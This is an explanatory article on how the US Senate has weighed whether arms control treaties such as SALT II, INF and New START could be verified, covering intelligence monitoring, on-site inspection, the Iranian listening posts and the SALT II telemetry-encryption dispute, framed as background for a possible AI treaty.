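# United States Senate fights over whether arms control treaties could be verified, and what they imply for an AI agreement

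## What does the Senate decide about an arms treaty, and what does verifying one mean?

Arms control treaties are agreements between states to limit, reduce or ban weapons. Under the United States Constitution, the president negotiates them but can ratify one only if two-thirds of the senators present vote for it. Since the 1970s, senators debating these treaties have repeatedly worried that the other side would cheat and American intelligence would miss it. Opponents raised this worry against SALT II, the 1979 treaty with the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, which never reached a vote. They raised it against the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which required both countries to destroy a whole class of missiles and passed almost unopposed. They raised it again in 1999 against the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected, and in 2010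 against New START, a treaty with Russia on strategic warheads and launchers, which the Senate approved after a hard fight. A treaty with China to limit artificial intelligence would also need a two-thirds vote, and opponents would very likely raise the same worry.

### How the Senate consents

The Senate decides whether to give a treaty its advice and consent. If it does, the president, not the Senate, can then ratify the treaty. When all 100 senators are present, consent takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can block a treaty. No president since the 1970s has had 67 senators from his own party, so each has needed votes from the other party. In the spring of 2010, Walker, in *Senate Consideration of New START*, counted 57 likely Democratic votes for that treaty, ten short of the 67 needed.

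New START followed the usual course. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed it on April 8, 2010. The Foreign Relations Committee, the Senate's lead committee on treaties, held hearings and approved a draft resolution on September 16. The full Senate consented to ratification on December 22, and the treaty took effect in February 2011, when the two governments exchanged instruments of ratification.

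Senators vote on a resolution of advice and consent, which many of them call a resolution of ratification. The committee or the full Senate can attach conditions, understandings and declarations to it, some of which bind only the president. The resolution on START, the 1991 treaty that preceded New START, required the president to list Soviet violations of earlier treaties alongside Soviet compliance with them, and to compare the military significance of the two. The Senate can require such a report, but it cannot easily make an administration write a good one. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, judged the president's report very poor because its section on the INF Treaty had four pages on violations and a fifth of a page on compliance. Hafemeister had worked on arms treaties for the committee at the time, so he is not a neutral reader, but the page counts are hard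 to dispute.

Two other committees examine treaties. Armed Services looks at what a treaty would do to American forces, and Intelligence looks, largely in private, at whether U.S. intelligence agencies could monitor the other side. In a 2020 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, a former Intelligence Committee staff member recalled the task of drafting a classified report for senators on New START's verification. In October 1999, the Republican and Democratic leaders of both committees argued publicly about the test ban treaty before the Foreign Relations Committee.

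The Senate decides how long this process takes. Senator Joseph Biden put a list into the record of that 1999 hearing, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Final Review of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2000), showing 23 days of committee hearings for the INF Treaty, 14 for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and one for the test ban. The Senate also doesn't have to vote at all. President Carter asked it to put off SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it never returned to the treaty. Jesse Helms, who chaired Foreign Relations in 1999, said SALT II was "effectively dead" once Carter made that request.

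### Watching and judging

The United States learns most of what it knows about a rival's weapons from outside the rival's territory, using satellites, radars and listening posts that diplomats call national technical means. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, Washington and Moscow would run such systems with or without a treaty because they want the intelligence. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper that Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman presented to a mock Senate hearing in Ohio, reports that the best satellites of the day could approach a resolution of six inches to a foot from about 100 miles up. Analysts could use the pictures to spot new missile silos and keep count of the submarines in a shipyard.

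A satellite cannot see how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone, so counting them requires an on-site inspection, a visit by one party's inspectors to the other's bases, factories or test sites. Under START, inspectors could pick a deployed missile at short notice and check that it carried no more warheads than its owner had declared.

The declaration comes from a data exchange, in which each side gives the other a list of its weapons and their locations. The list gives inspectors something definite to check, even though a side could lie on it. If the treaty confines missiles to declared sites, a single missile anywhere else is evidence of a breach, and nobody has to estimate the whole arsenal to prove it. Exchanging lists also exposes honest mistakes, as when the Soviet Union had to correct errors in its INF data in the summer of 1988.

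Telemetry is the stream of measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight, and the other side can record it too. Readings of fuel flow, for example, help analysts calculate a missile's range and its throw-weight, the payload it can lift. The other side learns much less if the tester encrypts the signal, so START barred the two countries from encrypting it and made them exchange tapes.

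All of these are forms of monitoring, which means collecting and analysing evidence. Verification is the further judgment of whether the other party is complying, which the Congressional Research Service's guide describes as essentially political. Evidence is rarely complete and treaty language is sometimes vague, so political leaders have to decide whether an ambiguous activity is a violation and whether it matters.

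The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. American seismographs detected the Soviet explosions, but to estimate their yield, analysts had to correct for the rock, which carries shock waves differently at the Soviet test site than in Nevada. In 1987, according to Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on testing, six American agencies considered the evidence and split evenly. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the office of the Secretary of Defense believed that the Soviets had probably broken the limit, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. President Reagan broke the tie and accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" violation. For three years, the official American finding rested on his choice between two interpretations of the same seismic data. President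 George H. W. Bush dropped the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet site and a better correction for the geology settled the matter.

### "Adequate" and "effective"

No treaty is perfectly verifiable, as Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told senators in 1999 while asking them to approve one. The practical question is how much uncertainty to accept. American governments have used two adjectives to describe verification that is good enough.

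President Nixon used the phrase "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to the SALT negotiators, and in 1977 Congress wrote "adequate verification" into the law governing the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The House had proposed "effective". The Senate preferred "adequate" because it thought the word less ambiguous, according to *The politics of verification*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, a treaty met the standard if American intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that could "pose a significant military risk or affect the strategic balance", and detect it "in time for the United States to respond effectively".

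Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, explained the reasoning to senators in his testimony on SALT II. Moscow faced what he called a double bind. Cheating small enough to escape notice would not matter militarily, and so would hardly be worth the political risk. But "any cheating serious enough to affect the military balance would be detectable" early enough for the United States to act. The argument works only if the largest violation that could stay hidden is smaller than the smallest one that would matter. With thousands of warheads on each side, Brown could plausibly say that it was. Critics who believed that even a marginal lead in nuclear weapons brings political power thought much smaller violations mattered, so in their view a violation could matter and still stay hidden.

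One senator told Brown that the word "adequately" bothered him, and asked how Mrs Brown would react if her husband told her he had been adequately faithful. Brown replied that "it would depend upon the alternative offered". Some critics made the senator's point seriously, arguing that every breach counts because a government that lets small ones pass loses its credibility over large ones. Others doubted that any amount of monitoring could reassure them. Amrom Katz, a sceptic about SALT, wrote: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." The same is true of any country, because anything successfully hidden has by definition not been found, so no satellite could ever remove this doubt.

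Officials in the Reagan administration sided with the stricter critics, at least in public. They argued that the Soviet Union had shown it was willing to break provisions even where it gained no military advantage, and that letting this go harmed the United States politically. So they replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first arms control director, said the administration would not confine itself to limits that satellites could check, and wanted provisions that would also "limit the likelihood of ambiguous situations developing". *The Verification Issue* (Dewey 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, took "effective" to mean an emphasis on on-site inspection.

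Yet the definition that Paul Nitze, Reagan's veteran arms control adviser, gave at the INF hearings sounds much like the old one. It required that if the other side moved beyond the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States would detect it "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". Nitze had already explained how this worked in a December 1987 speech, preserved in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). His argument was Brown's double bind, although the treaty now provided for inspectors as well. He conceded that the Soviets might hide a missile on their territory. But they could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or keep up the bases to support them without American intelligence noticing, and without those things the missiles would not be a militarily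 significant force.

The standard shifted somewhat in 1992, when Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition to the Senate and added that monitoring should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations that do not present immediate risk to U.S. security". But the Congressional Research Service concluded that the two standards had looked quite similar in testimony to the Senate, and SIPRI had dismissed the change of word in the 1980s as little more than semantics and symbolism. That seems about right on the wording alone, since both standards require that the United States be able to find militarily significant cheating in time to respond.

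### Why there is no number

Neither standard specifies how likely detection has to be, how much cheating is significant, or how many months count as "in time". Milburn and Watman, in their paper for the mock hearing, tried to put a number on detection. They considered a secret new Soviet weapon, which would have to pass through development, testing, production and deployment. If the Americans had only an even chance of noticing each stage, the chance that they would miss all four would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. This calculation treats the four stages as independent, which is optimistic, because a government that hides its tests well probably hides its factories well too. It also leaves out extra copies of an existing weapon, which need no new development.

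Even if the 6 percent figure is right, someone still has to judge whether it is good enough. SIPRI pointed out that one official might insist on a 90 percent chance of detection while another might think 30 percent enough to deter cheating, and that technical facts cannot settle which of them is right. The intelligence agencies grade their confidence on a scale, which the Congressional Research Service (1982) gave as running from high to very low, but they do not decide how much is enough.

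Military significance is no easier to define. One proposal at the time would have halted the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for bombs. Its supporters called it adequately verifiable if monitors had a reasonable chance of catching secret production above a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years, or one percent a year. SIPRI estimated that this margin was enough for at least 1,000 nuclear weapons. Brown remarked that a president who defended such a margin would quite likely find himself on the front page of the *New York Times*.

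The phrase "in time to respond" assumes that the United States would respond. Many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected it to detect Soviet violations and then do nothing, because it lacked either the weapons or the will, and they opposed the treaties for that reason, however good the monitoring was. A senator who agreed with them could present the objection as one about verification, but better satellites or inspections would not have won that senator's vote.

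### The votes

The table below lists the best-known cases, including two that have had little or no mention so far: the Chemical Weapons Convention, a worldwide ban on chemical arms, and the Moscow Treaty of 2002, a short agreement with Russia to reduce deployed strategic warheads.

| Treaty | Year | President | Main means of verification | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | 1979 | Carter | National technical means and a simple data exchange | No floor vote |
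| INF Treaty | 1988 | Reagan | National technical means, detailed data exchange, on-site inspections | Consent, 93–5 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | Clinton | Declarations, and inspections by an international body | Consent, 74–26 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty | 1999 | Clinton | International sensor network, national technical means, on-site inspections if 30 of 51 council members agree | Rejected, 48–51 |
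| Moscow Treaty | 2003 | George W. Bush | No provisions of its own | Consent, 95–0 |
| New START | 2010 | Obama | National technical means, data exchange, on-site inspections, some telemetry | Consent, 71–26 |

*The year is that of the Senate vote; for SALT II, that of signature.*

The margins are narrower than they look because a treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting. With 97 voting, New START needed 65 votes and got six more than that. The Chemical Weapons Convention got seven more than it needed, and the test ban did not reach even a simple majority. The strength of the verification provisions does not predict the result by itself, since the only treaty in the table without any is also the only one that nobody voted against.

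## How do intelligence agencies judge whether cheating would be caught?

Before the Senate votes on an arms treaty, American intelligence agencies tell senators how well they could monitor its limits. Most of their assessments are secret, so the public usually learns of them from officials and senators who have read them and want the treaty to pass or fail. SALT II is the easiest case to follow because the Senate Intelligence Committee published a short summary of a classified review, *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor*, in October 1979, while the treaty was still before the Senate.

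### From collection to an estimate

Analysts begin with the treaty's text, which determines what they have to look for. The Congressional Research Service points out that this is a narrower job than ordinary intelligence work. A missile's accuracy matters to the Air Force, but if a treaty does not limit accuracy, analysts do not have to measure it to check compliance.

SALT II had counting limits, such as a ceiling of 2,250 on long-range missiles and bombers combined, and qualitative limits on how far either side could change or improve its weapons. According to the Mershon Center paper, satellite pictures worked well for checking the counting limits, but analysts relied on watching missile tests to check the qualitative ones. Radars in the Aleutian Islands tracked the flight, ships near the impact area measured the warheads as they came down, and satellites picked up telemetry. Analysts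 had to infer the missile's characteristics from all these readings together, which is one reason the loss of American listening posts in Iran in early 1979 caused alarm.

The agencies set out their joint view in a National Intelligence Estimate, as they did for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and New START in 2010. In other cases the director of central intelligence, who until 2005 ran the CIA and also spoke for the other agencies, sent his own assessment. The cover of the CIA's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Late 1990s* (1988), a joint estimate, lists the CIA, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, and the intelligence offices of the State and Energy Departments. The Army and Navy intelligence chiefs also took part. Some of these offices serve departments that buy weapons, and one serves the department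 that negotiates treaties, so they do not all have the same interests when they assess the evidence.

The director of central intelligence does not normally say whether a treaty is worth having. In November 1988 William Webster, then the director, sent the White House his assessment of how well the agencies could monitor START. *DCI START Monitoring Assessment*, a memo by the White House aides Brooks, Kelly and Linhard, summarized it. The hardest problems were mobile missiles, the number of warheads on deployed missiles, and the number of bombers carrying cruise missiles. Webster noted that he did "not assess the tradeoffs" between monitoring confidence and considerations such as cost, the readiness of American forces and the threat from Soviet spies. Tougher inspections might have raised his confidence, but they would also have let Soviet inspectors into more American bases and factories.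 The president had to decide whether that was a good exchange.

### What the committee found in 1979

Birch Bayh, a Democrat, chaired the Intelligence Committee, and Barry Goldwater, a Republican, was vice chairman. Its members visited the talks in Geneva repeatedly and examined the negotiating record. They found that most of SALT II's counting limits could be monitored with "high or high-moderate confidence". Confidence was high to moderate for most of the qualitative limits and low for some provisions, which the public summary did not identify.

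According to a footnote, the grades describe the uncertainty in the monitoring, either as a quantity or as a probability of detection, and "do not suggest the military significance" of that uncertainty. "High confidence" could therefore mean a small margin of error in a count of silos, or a good chance of noticing a forbidden test. The committee published neither the margins nor the probabilities, so outsiders could not tell how much hidden cheating each grade allowed for.

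The grades were also based on "current Soviet practices", which the Soviets could change to make monitoring harder. The treaty permitted some of these changes. It banned deliberate concealment but allowed lesser measures that would still hinder monitoring, and it did not define which collection systems counted as national technical means. Even so, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the treaty would improve American monitoring of the forces it limited, since without the treaty the Soviets could conceal whatever they liked.

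The members had reason to be careful about predictions. The agencies had overestimated some Soviet deployments and underestimated others, and two Soviet missiles had surprised them after SALT I, the 1972 agreements that preceded SALT II. American negotiators thought they had stopped the Soviets from replacing light missiles with heavy ones, but the Soviets then replaced the SS-11 with the much larger SS-19, which they fitted into slightly enlarged SS-11 silos. The negotiators had also let the Soviet Union have more missile submarines than the United States to make up for the Soviets' worse geography. But the new Soviet submarine missile, the SS-N-8, had a longer range than the negotiators expected, which made geography matter less. The committee described both cases as surprises, not violations. Counting silos or submarines more accurately would not have prevented either one, since the mistake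 was about what the Soviets would put in them.

To reduce such surprises, the committee wanted analysts to draw up "warning signs" of unexpected Soviet moves. They could study Soviet negotiating tactics for hints of weapons that Moscow was trying to protect. It wanted outside technical experts to write "cheating scenarios" using only as much information about American intelligence methods as the Soviets probably had. This restriction makes sense because a Soviet planner would choose how to cheat based on what he believed the Americans could see. The committee also asked for periodic competing analyses by experts who disagreed.

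The Senate Intelligence Committee's 1992 report on START, *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty*, is similarly mixed. The committee agreed with the director that the agencies could monitor "most aspects of the Treaty well", but warned senators of lower confidence in some areas. This time it named those areas in public. They included mobile missiles kept in reserve and the number of warheads that some missiles actually carried.

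### A worked example

An example with invented numbers makes the 1979 footnote easier to follow. Suppose a treaty allows each side 1,000 missile launchers, American analysts can count Soviet launchers to within 50 either way, and it would take 200 extra launchers to affect the military balance.

Suppose a treaty limits the Soviets to 1,000 launchers, and analysts can count them to within 50. If the Soviets have exactly 1,000, the analysts will count between 950 and 1,050. If the Soviets have 1,200, the count will be between 1,150 and 1,250. These ranges do not overlap, so the analysts cannot mistake significant cheating for compliance. They could miss a smaller violation, since they might count 1,040 launchers as 1,000. But if the Soviets exceed the limit by more than 100, even the lowest possible count is above 1,050, which is higher than any count of a force within the limit.

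If the analysts can count only to within 300, a force of 1,000 launchers could produce any count from 700 to 1,300, and a force of 1,200 any count from 900 to 1,500, so a count of 1,100 would fit either. The Soviets would need more than 600 extra launchers before the count was certain to prove a violation, which is three times the number that matters militarily.

| | Uncertainty of 50 | Uncertainty of 300 |
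|---|---|---|
| Possible counts if the Soviets have 1,000 launchers | 950 to 1,050 | 700 to 1,300 |
| Possible counts if they have 1,200 | 1,150 to 1,250 | 900 to 1,500 |
| Counts that fit both | None | 900 to 1,300 |
| Excess that is certain to show | More than 100 | More than 600 |

*Illustrative figures. Militarily significant cheating begins at 200 extra launchers.*

The answer also changes if the uncertainty stays at 50 and a senator decides that 20 extra launchers would matter. The analysts would report the same confidence as before, but the monitoring would no longer be good enough for that senator.

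A margin of error is usually a range that probably contains the true number, so the true number can fall outside it. Analysts also observe repeatedly, and a force that takes years to build may be obvious by the third year even if it was ambiguous in the first. Repeated observation helps much less against good concealment, because analysts may miss the same hidden launchers every time.

The size of the permitted force matters too. In 1961 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, argued that countries could tolerate less uncertainty as they disarmed, since ten hidden weapons matter far more beside 50 legal ones than beside 5,000. Krass (1985) discusses this argument in *Verification* and considers it a poor guide to politics. Arsenals had grown since 1961, so by Wiesner's reasoning demands for verification should have eased, but they had become stricter.

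### From estimate to verdict

The administration uses the agencies' assessment to decide whether a treaty is verifiable enough. In 1979 the director of central intelligence, Stansfield Turner, came close to making that judgment himself. After testifying in closed session, he sent Senator Frank Church, the chairman of Foreign Relations, a letter with an unclassified conclusion that Church could use as he saw fit. In the letter, from the files of the CIA (1979), Turner wrote that the agencies could monitor most provisions well enough to be confident that the Soviets could not gain "a substantial strategic advantage through cheating". For the few remaining provisions, he believed the Soviets would find the risks of cheating too great for the likely gains.

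That last belief is a prediction about Soviet behaviour, which satellites could not confirm. A senator who thought Soviet leaders were reckless could accept everything Turner wrote about monitoring and still vote against the treaty.

Public statements were simpler still. In February 1979, four months before the treaty was signed, Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman, argued in Scientific American's *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement* (1979) that the United States had "ample" means to detect any cheating that brought a significant military advantage. When the committee's findings came out in October, the White House responded with *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), which correctly repeated two of them: the treaty would improve monitoring, and without it the Soviets could hide more. The statement concluded that verification had been "satisfactorily resolved",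 but it left out the provisions that could be monitored only with low confidence and the obstructive measures that the treaty allowed. The committee's public summary had not called the treaty adequately verifiable; that was the administration's own conclusion.

Opponents could be just as selective. Senator Jake Garn of Utah, a Republican member of the same committee, argued against the treaty in a September 1979 talk, published in Imprimis as *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations* (1979). While explaining why the figure for Soviet military spending was only an estimate, he called Soviet society very closed and said, "We don't really know what they are doing". Estimating a secret budget is a different problem from counting silos, and a month later his committee reported much higher confidence in silo counts.

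The committee's findings could support either vote. Supporters could cite the high confidence in most counting limits and argue that rejecting the treaty would leave the United States knowing less, while opponents could cite the low-confidence provisions and the room for concealment. The supporters' argument about knowing less is strong, but it does not fully answer the opponents. The United States needs a fair idea of how many missiles the Soviets have with or without a treaty, but under a treaty it also needs to know whether that number is over the limit, because it is holding back its own forces in return. So a treaty can improve American intelligence and still contain limits that the agencies cannot check.

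Senators' expectations of Soviet behaviour also matter. Krass describes a system in which one side moves a fixed number of missile launchers among a much larger number of shelters, and opens some shelters at random for the other side's satellites to inspect. Suppose, again for illustration, that the treaty allows 200 launchers among 4,000 shelters, and the owner opens 400. The satellites should detect about 20 launchers, give or take four or so, if the owner is complying, and about 25, give or take five, if the owner has 250 launchers. A count of 23 would be unremarkable in either case, so whether a senator finds it reassuring or suspicious will depend on whether they already expected cheating.

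Once a treaty is in force, officials have to make the same kind of judgment about particular events. Robert Buchheim, the American member of the Standing Consultative Commission, where Washington and Moscow discussed complaints, explained the process in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). It began when American intelligence found that something questionable had happened, or might have. After a period of study, the Americans could raise it with the Soviets. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* mentions two groups that worked on such questions, an intelligence steering group on monitoring and a working group of the National Security Council. The Intelligence Committee thought the commission was useful when the United States pressed its case there. It found that American complaints had stopped Soviet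 concealment from expanding.

### When agencies disagree

An intelligence estimate can record a disagreement without settling it. The Soviet SS-19 missile had surprised analysts after SALT I, and they later disagreed about its accuracy. In 1977 intelligence projections showed its accuracy improving faster than expected, and the Pentagon warned of a threat to American missile silos by the early 1980s. Gordon reports in *CIA Downgrades Estimate of Soviet SS-19* that the CIA had changed its mind by the mid-1980s. It now thought half the missile's warheads would land within about 400 metres of the target, a radius more than a third larger than its previous estimate. With that accuracy, even two warheads would probably fail to destroy a silo. The Defense Intelligence Agency kept to the older view, and its dissent was recorded in a footnote to the estimate, which used the CIA's figure in the main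 text. Government officials then described both positions to Gordon, while the Joint Chiefs continued to state publicly that the best SS-19s could destroy hardened targets.

Agencies can also disagree because they start from different assumptions. In 1988 the Joint Chiefs' briefing on START showed a significant American lead in warheads, while Webster's assessment showed a much larger Soviet force than the briefing did. Brooks and colleagues explained that the Joint Chiefs had assumed no Soviet breakout, whereas Webster had assumed that the Soviets would expand their forces by both legal and illegal means. The totals could differ without either side having miscounted, but a senator shown only the totals could easily have thought the dispute was about the evidence.

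Senators can question the agencies in closed session. When Buchheim testified in September 1979, officials from the CIA, the State Department's intelligence bureau and the Joint Chiefs' staff were in the room, and the published transcript has gaps where the administration removed secret material. Regular access to the agencies makes senators somewhat less dependent on the Pentagon's account. Senator Patrick Leahy, then vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, praised the CIA for reporting accurately on Soviet threats instead of telling people what they wanted to hear at budget time (Gordon 1986).

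Senators and the public also hear about disagreements through leaks, which are much less reliable. Krass quotes a congressman who said that one person leaks evidence as proof of a violation, another leaks contrary evidence as proof that nothing happened, and people stop trusting the whole process. Political pressure can also distort estimates before senators see them. A former National Security Council analyst recalled that, during the SALT I talks, the staff had to project Soviet submarine production so that Moscow's proposals fell in the middle of the range.

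The Senate Intelligence Committee also found that the government had sometimes temporarily withheld intelligence on possible Soviet violations of SALT I from executive officials who needed it. Congress did not receive the intelligence on SALT I monitoring either, because it had no intelligence oversight committee at the time. For SALT II, the Director of Central Intelligence and the heads of the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency all acknowledged a duty to keep the new committee "fully and currently" informed.

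## Why was verification the weak point of SALT II?

President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on June 18, 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later. The treaty, which was to run through 1985, set equal ceilings on each side's long-range missiles and bombers. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* lists a lower ceiling of 1,320 on systems with MIRVs, multiple warheads that can each hit a separate target. Each side could develop only one new type of intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and neither could add warheads to the types it already had.

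Neither side would admit inspectors. Newsweek's *The Key SALT Issue* (1979) reported that American negotiators had asked for inspections of missile sites during SALT I, but Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger settled for a promise not to interfere with national technical means, each country's own monitoring equipment. SALT II kept that arrangement, so the United States would have to check the treaty with its own equipment, and it lost some of its best equipment a few months before the signing.

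### The listening posts in Iran

The CIA ran two posts in northern Iran. The older one, at Behshahr near the Caspian Sea, dated from the late 1950s. The other, near Kabkan, was 6,500 feet up a mountain overlooking the Soviet border, about 650 miles from the missile test range at Tyuratam. Both closed during the Iranian revolution, according to 1979 newspaper reports reprinted in FAS's *A Sourcebook on the TACKSMAN I and TACKSMAN II ELINT Bases* (2024). The Americans abandoned Behshahr on January 31, and revolutionaries held the Kabkan technicians captive before they got out in late February. In May, Iranian airmen were still running the equipment at Behshahr, but there were no technicians to use it.

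The Iranian posts mattered because they could follow Soviet missile tests at lower altitudes, while the booster was still firing. Radar and radio receivers generally need a clear line of sight to the missile, so a more distant station picks it up only after it has climbed above the horizon. Time's *Spies in the Sky* (1979) reported that the posts, working with satellites, had helped the United States learn a missile's length, diameter and launch weight. The posts also operated around the clock and could alert satellites and aircraft in Alaska in time to observe the end of a flight.

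Other systems could supply part of this, as the table shows.

| Source | What it could still supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ground stations in Turkey | Tracking of the missile's ascent | Older equipment, farther from the test range |
| Satellites | Pictures of the missile before launch, detection of its exhaust, some telemetry | Could not fully replace the posts for several years |
| U-2 reconnaissance aircraft | Telemetry, if a plane was in position | Less sensitive antennas, and a need for advance warning of the test |
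| Radar in the Aleutians, with ships and aircraft near the target | Measurements of the descending warheads | Too far away to observe the launch |

Experts disagreed about how much these systems could recover together. *The Battle Over Verification* (Bennett and Kupperman, 1979), a pair of newspaper essays, gave opposing views on whether the United States could determine a missile's throw-weight. Paul Bennett, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote that analysts could calculate it from the Aleutian radar's tracking of the warheads. Charles Kupperman, of the Committee on the Present Danger, which opposed the treaty, wrote that the loss of the monitoring stations in Iran had virtually eliminated the American ability to verify throw-weight. Neither could publish the radar's accuracy, so readers could not tell who was right.

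Bennett expected quick help from better ground stations in Turkey and from U-2 flights, but both ran into trouble. The Turkish prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, would not allow the flights unless Moscow accepted them. Washington then offered a different aircraft, the WB-57, based in Turkey with a Turkish crew member, which Ecevit liked even less because it involved his country more deeply. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Turkey to the Department of State*, Ecevit told the American ambassador on September 19 that a Soviet official had recently expressed "rigid" opposition to the flights. Ecevit preferred to modernize the ground stations, but the ambassador replied that this would not help because the stations could not pick up the required data.

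An aide named Henze forwarded the telegram to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, and called the Soviet pressure on Turkey "evidence of severe bad faith". He asked why Moscow, if it wanted the treaty, was obstructing arrangements that would help the Senate approve it. Soviet leaders had an obvious reason to dislike American spy planes near their border, whatever they thought of the treaty. Still, after this episode the gap in American equipment also raised questions about Soviet intentions.

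### One year or five

On April 12, 1979, a reporter asked Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, whether losing the posts had lowered his confidence in the American ability to verify the treaty. He answered "Yes," according to the transcript (Turner, 1979, *Intelligence in a Changing World*). He would not say whether the treaty was still verifiable. He said that judgment was for policymakers to make, and that senators would stop trusting his account of the monitoring if he took a side.

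Senators critical of the treaty soon leaked testimony that Turner had given the Intelligence Committee in closed session. Burt (1979), in *U.S. Says Arms Talks Have Now Resolved Virtually All Issues*, reported Turner as saying that the United States could not fully make up for the loss until 1984. Opponents quoted this as "five years." Harold Brown, the defense secretary, said in a statement that full recovery would take until 1983 or 1984, but that regaining enough capability to verify SALT II would take only about a year (*Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80*, The New York Times, 1979). A CIA spokesman then gave matching estimates of five years and one year.

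So Brown and Turner agreed on the date of full recovery but differed over what to tell the public. White House officials were annoyed that Turner had given the committee the longer figure without vouching for the treaty. Some officials said he had earlier vetoed spending on satellites that could have replaced the posts. Senator Jake Garn, the Utah Republican on the Intelligence Committee, rejected the shorter figure. He said nothing could make up for the loss of the posts and called verification "an impossible task".

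Brown also had an answer to the year-long gap. A new Soviet ICBM would need about 20 test flights over several years, and analysts would judge it on the whole series, so they could miss some flights, or lose some data from others, and still learn what they needed. This is a good answer if the misses are accidental, but a weaker one if the remaining stations are all unable to observe the same part of a flight, because that part could then go unrecorded in all 20 tests.

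In late April the administration released some previously secret data to make its case. The Press' *U.S. bid to ease S.A.L.T. fears* (1979) reported that the data showed the United States had tracked a large SS-18 missile from Tyuratam to the Kamchatka Peninsula without the Iranian posts. This proved that the United States could still follow a flight, but not that it could measure the booster closely enough to enforce the treaty.

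The difference between one year and five depended on how much of the intelligence collected by the Iranian posts was relevant to SALT II. The CIA spokesman said that much of it was not, so the United States did not need all of it back to check for cheating. The Mershon Center paper made this its main reply to fears about Iran.

The argument answers worries about qualities that SALT II did not limit, such as accuracy, but the treaty did limit changes to existing missiles. If the Soviets changed a key characteristic by more than 5 percent, the missile counted as a new type, and each side was allowed only one new type. Time reported that the posts had helped to measure characteristics including length, diameter and launch weight. Suppose an existing missile weighed 200 tons at launch. A modified version could weigh up to 210 tons, so analysts who could estimate its weight only to within 15 tons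 could not reliably tell a legal 205-ton missile from an illegal 215-ton one. To verify this limit, the administration needed the replacement systems to be precise, but it could not say in public how precise they were.

### The dispute over encryption

The other way to learn about a booster was to read its telemetry. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (Robinson, 1979) reported that an ICBM transmitted about 50 channels of data during a test. One official told Robinson that analysts might lose the fuel-flow readings if the Soviets encoded the data. Analysts used those readings to calculate weights, which could show whether the Soviets were testing a modified old missile or a new one.

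Telemetry also helped with counting warheads. The upper part of a MIRVed missile manoeuvres to aim and release each warhead in turn, and both radar and telemetry can reveal those manoeuvres. The treaty counted them as releases even if no warhead came off, as had happened in several SS-18 tests, so the Soviets could not test a missile's ability to release extra warheads and then claim that it carried only the number dropped.

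In July 1978 the Soviets encoded much of the telemetry, or test data, from an SS-18 missile test. American negotiators asked for a ban on encoding and did not get one. Soviet negotiators maintained at first that telemetry was irrelevant to verification. In December, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance raised the matter with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in Geneva. Vance's *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (1978) reports that Gromyko had accepted an obligation not to deny telemetry needed for verification, but had not expressly acknowledged that withholding telemetry could impede verification. The next day Vance told him that encoding data as in the July test would violate even the Soviet wording. Gromyko "did not contradict" this, according to the *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978). Carter wrote on his copy that the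 Soviets seemed not to want an agreement at that time.

The final rule let each side transmit its test data, or telemetry, however it liked, including in code. The exception was that neither side could deliberately deny the other access to telemetry "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty" (Bernard, 2016, *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War*). The rule did not list the channels that each side had to leave readable.

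Edward Rowny, the general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, called this a "Catch 22" in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. The Soviets promised not to encode data bearing on the treaty's provisions, he recalled, and then refused to put the provisions the Americans wanted into the treaty. Robinson's official saw a second circular problem. To prove a violation, analysts would have to show that an encoded channel contained data relevant to the treaty, but the Soviets used a code that was all but impossible to break.

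The rule still had some value, because analysts could notice when they could no longer read a channel they had relied on for years, and ask why. Washington also tried to settle the rule's meaning by example. The Soviets had encoded another SS-18 test on December 21, while Vance and Gromyko were meeting. *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (Burt, 1979) reported that the administration had told Moscow the new rule would ban such encoding, and that the Soviets had not yet replied. The Americans had a clear interpretation of their own, but Gromyko had not confirmed it and the Soviets had not signed a list of what the rule banned.

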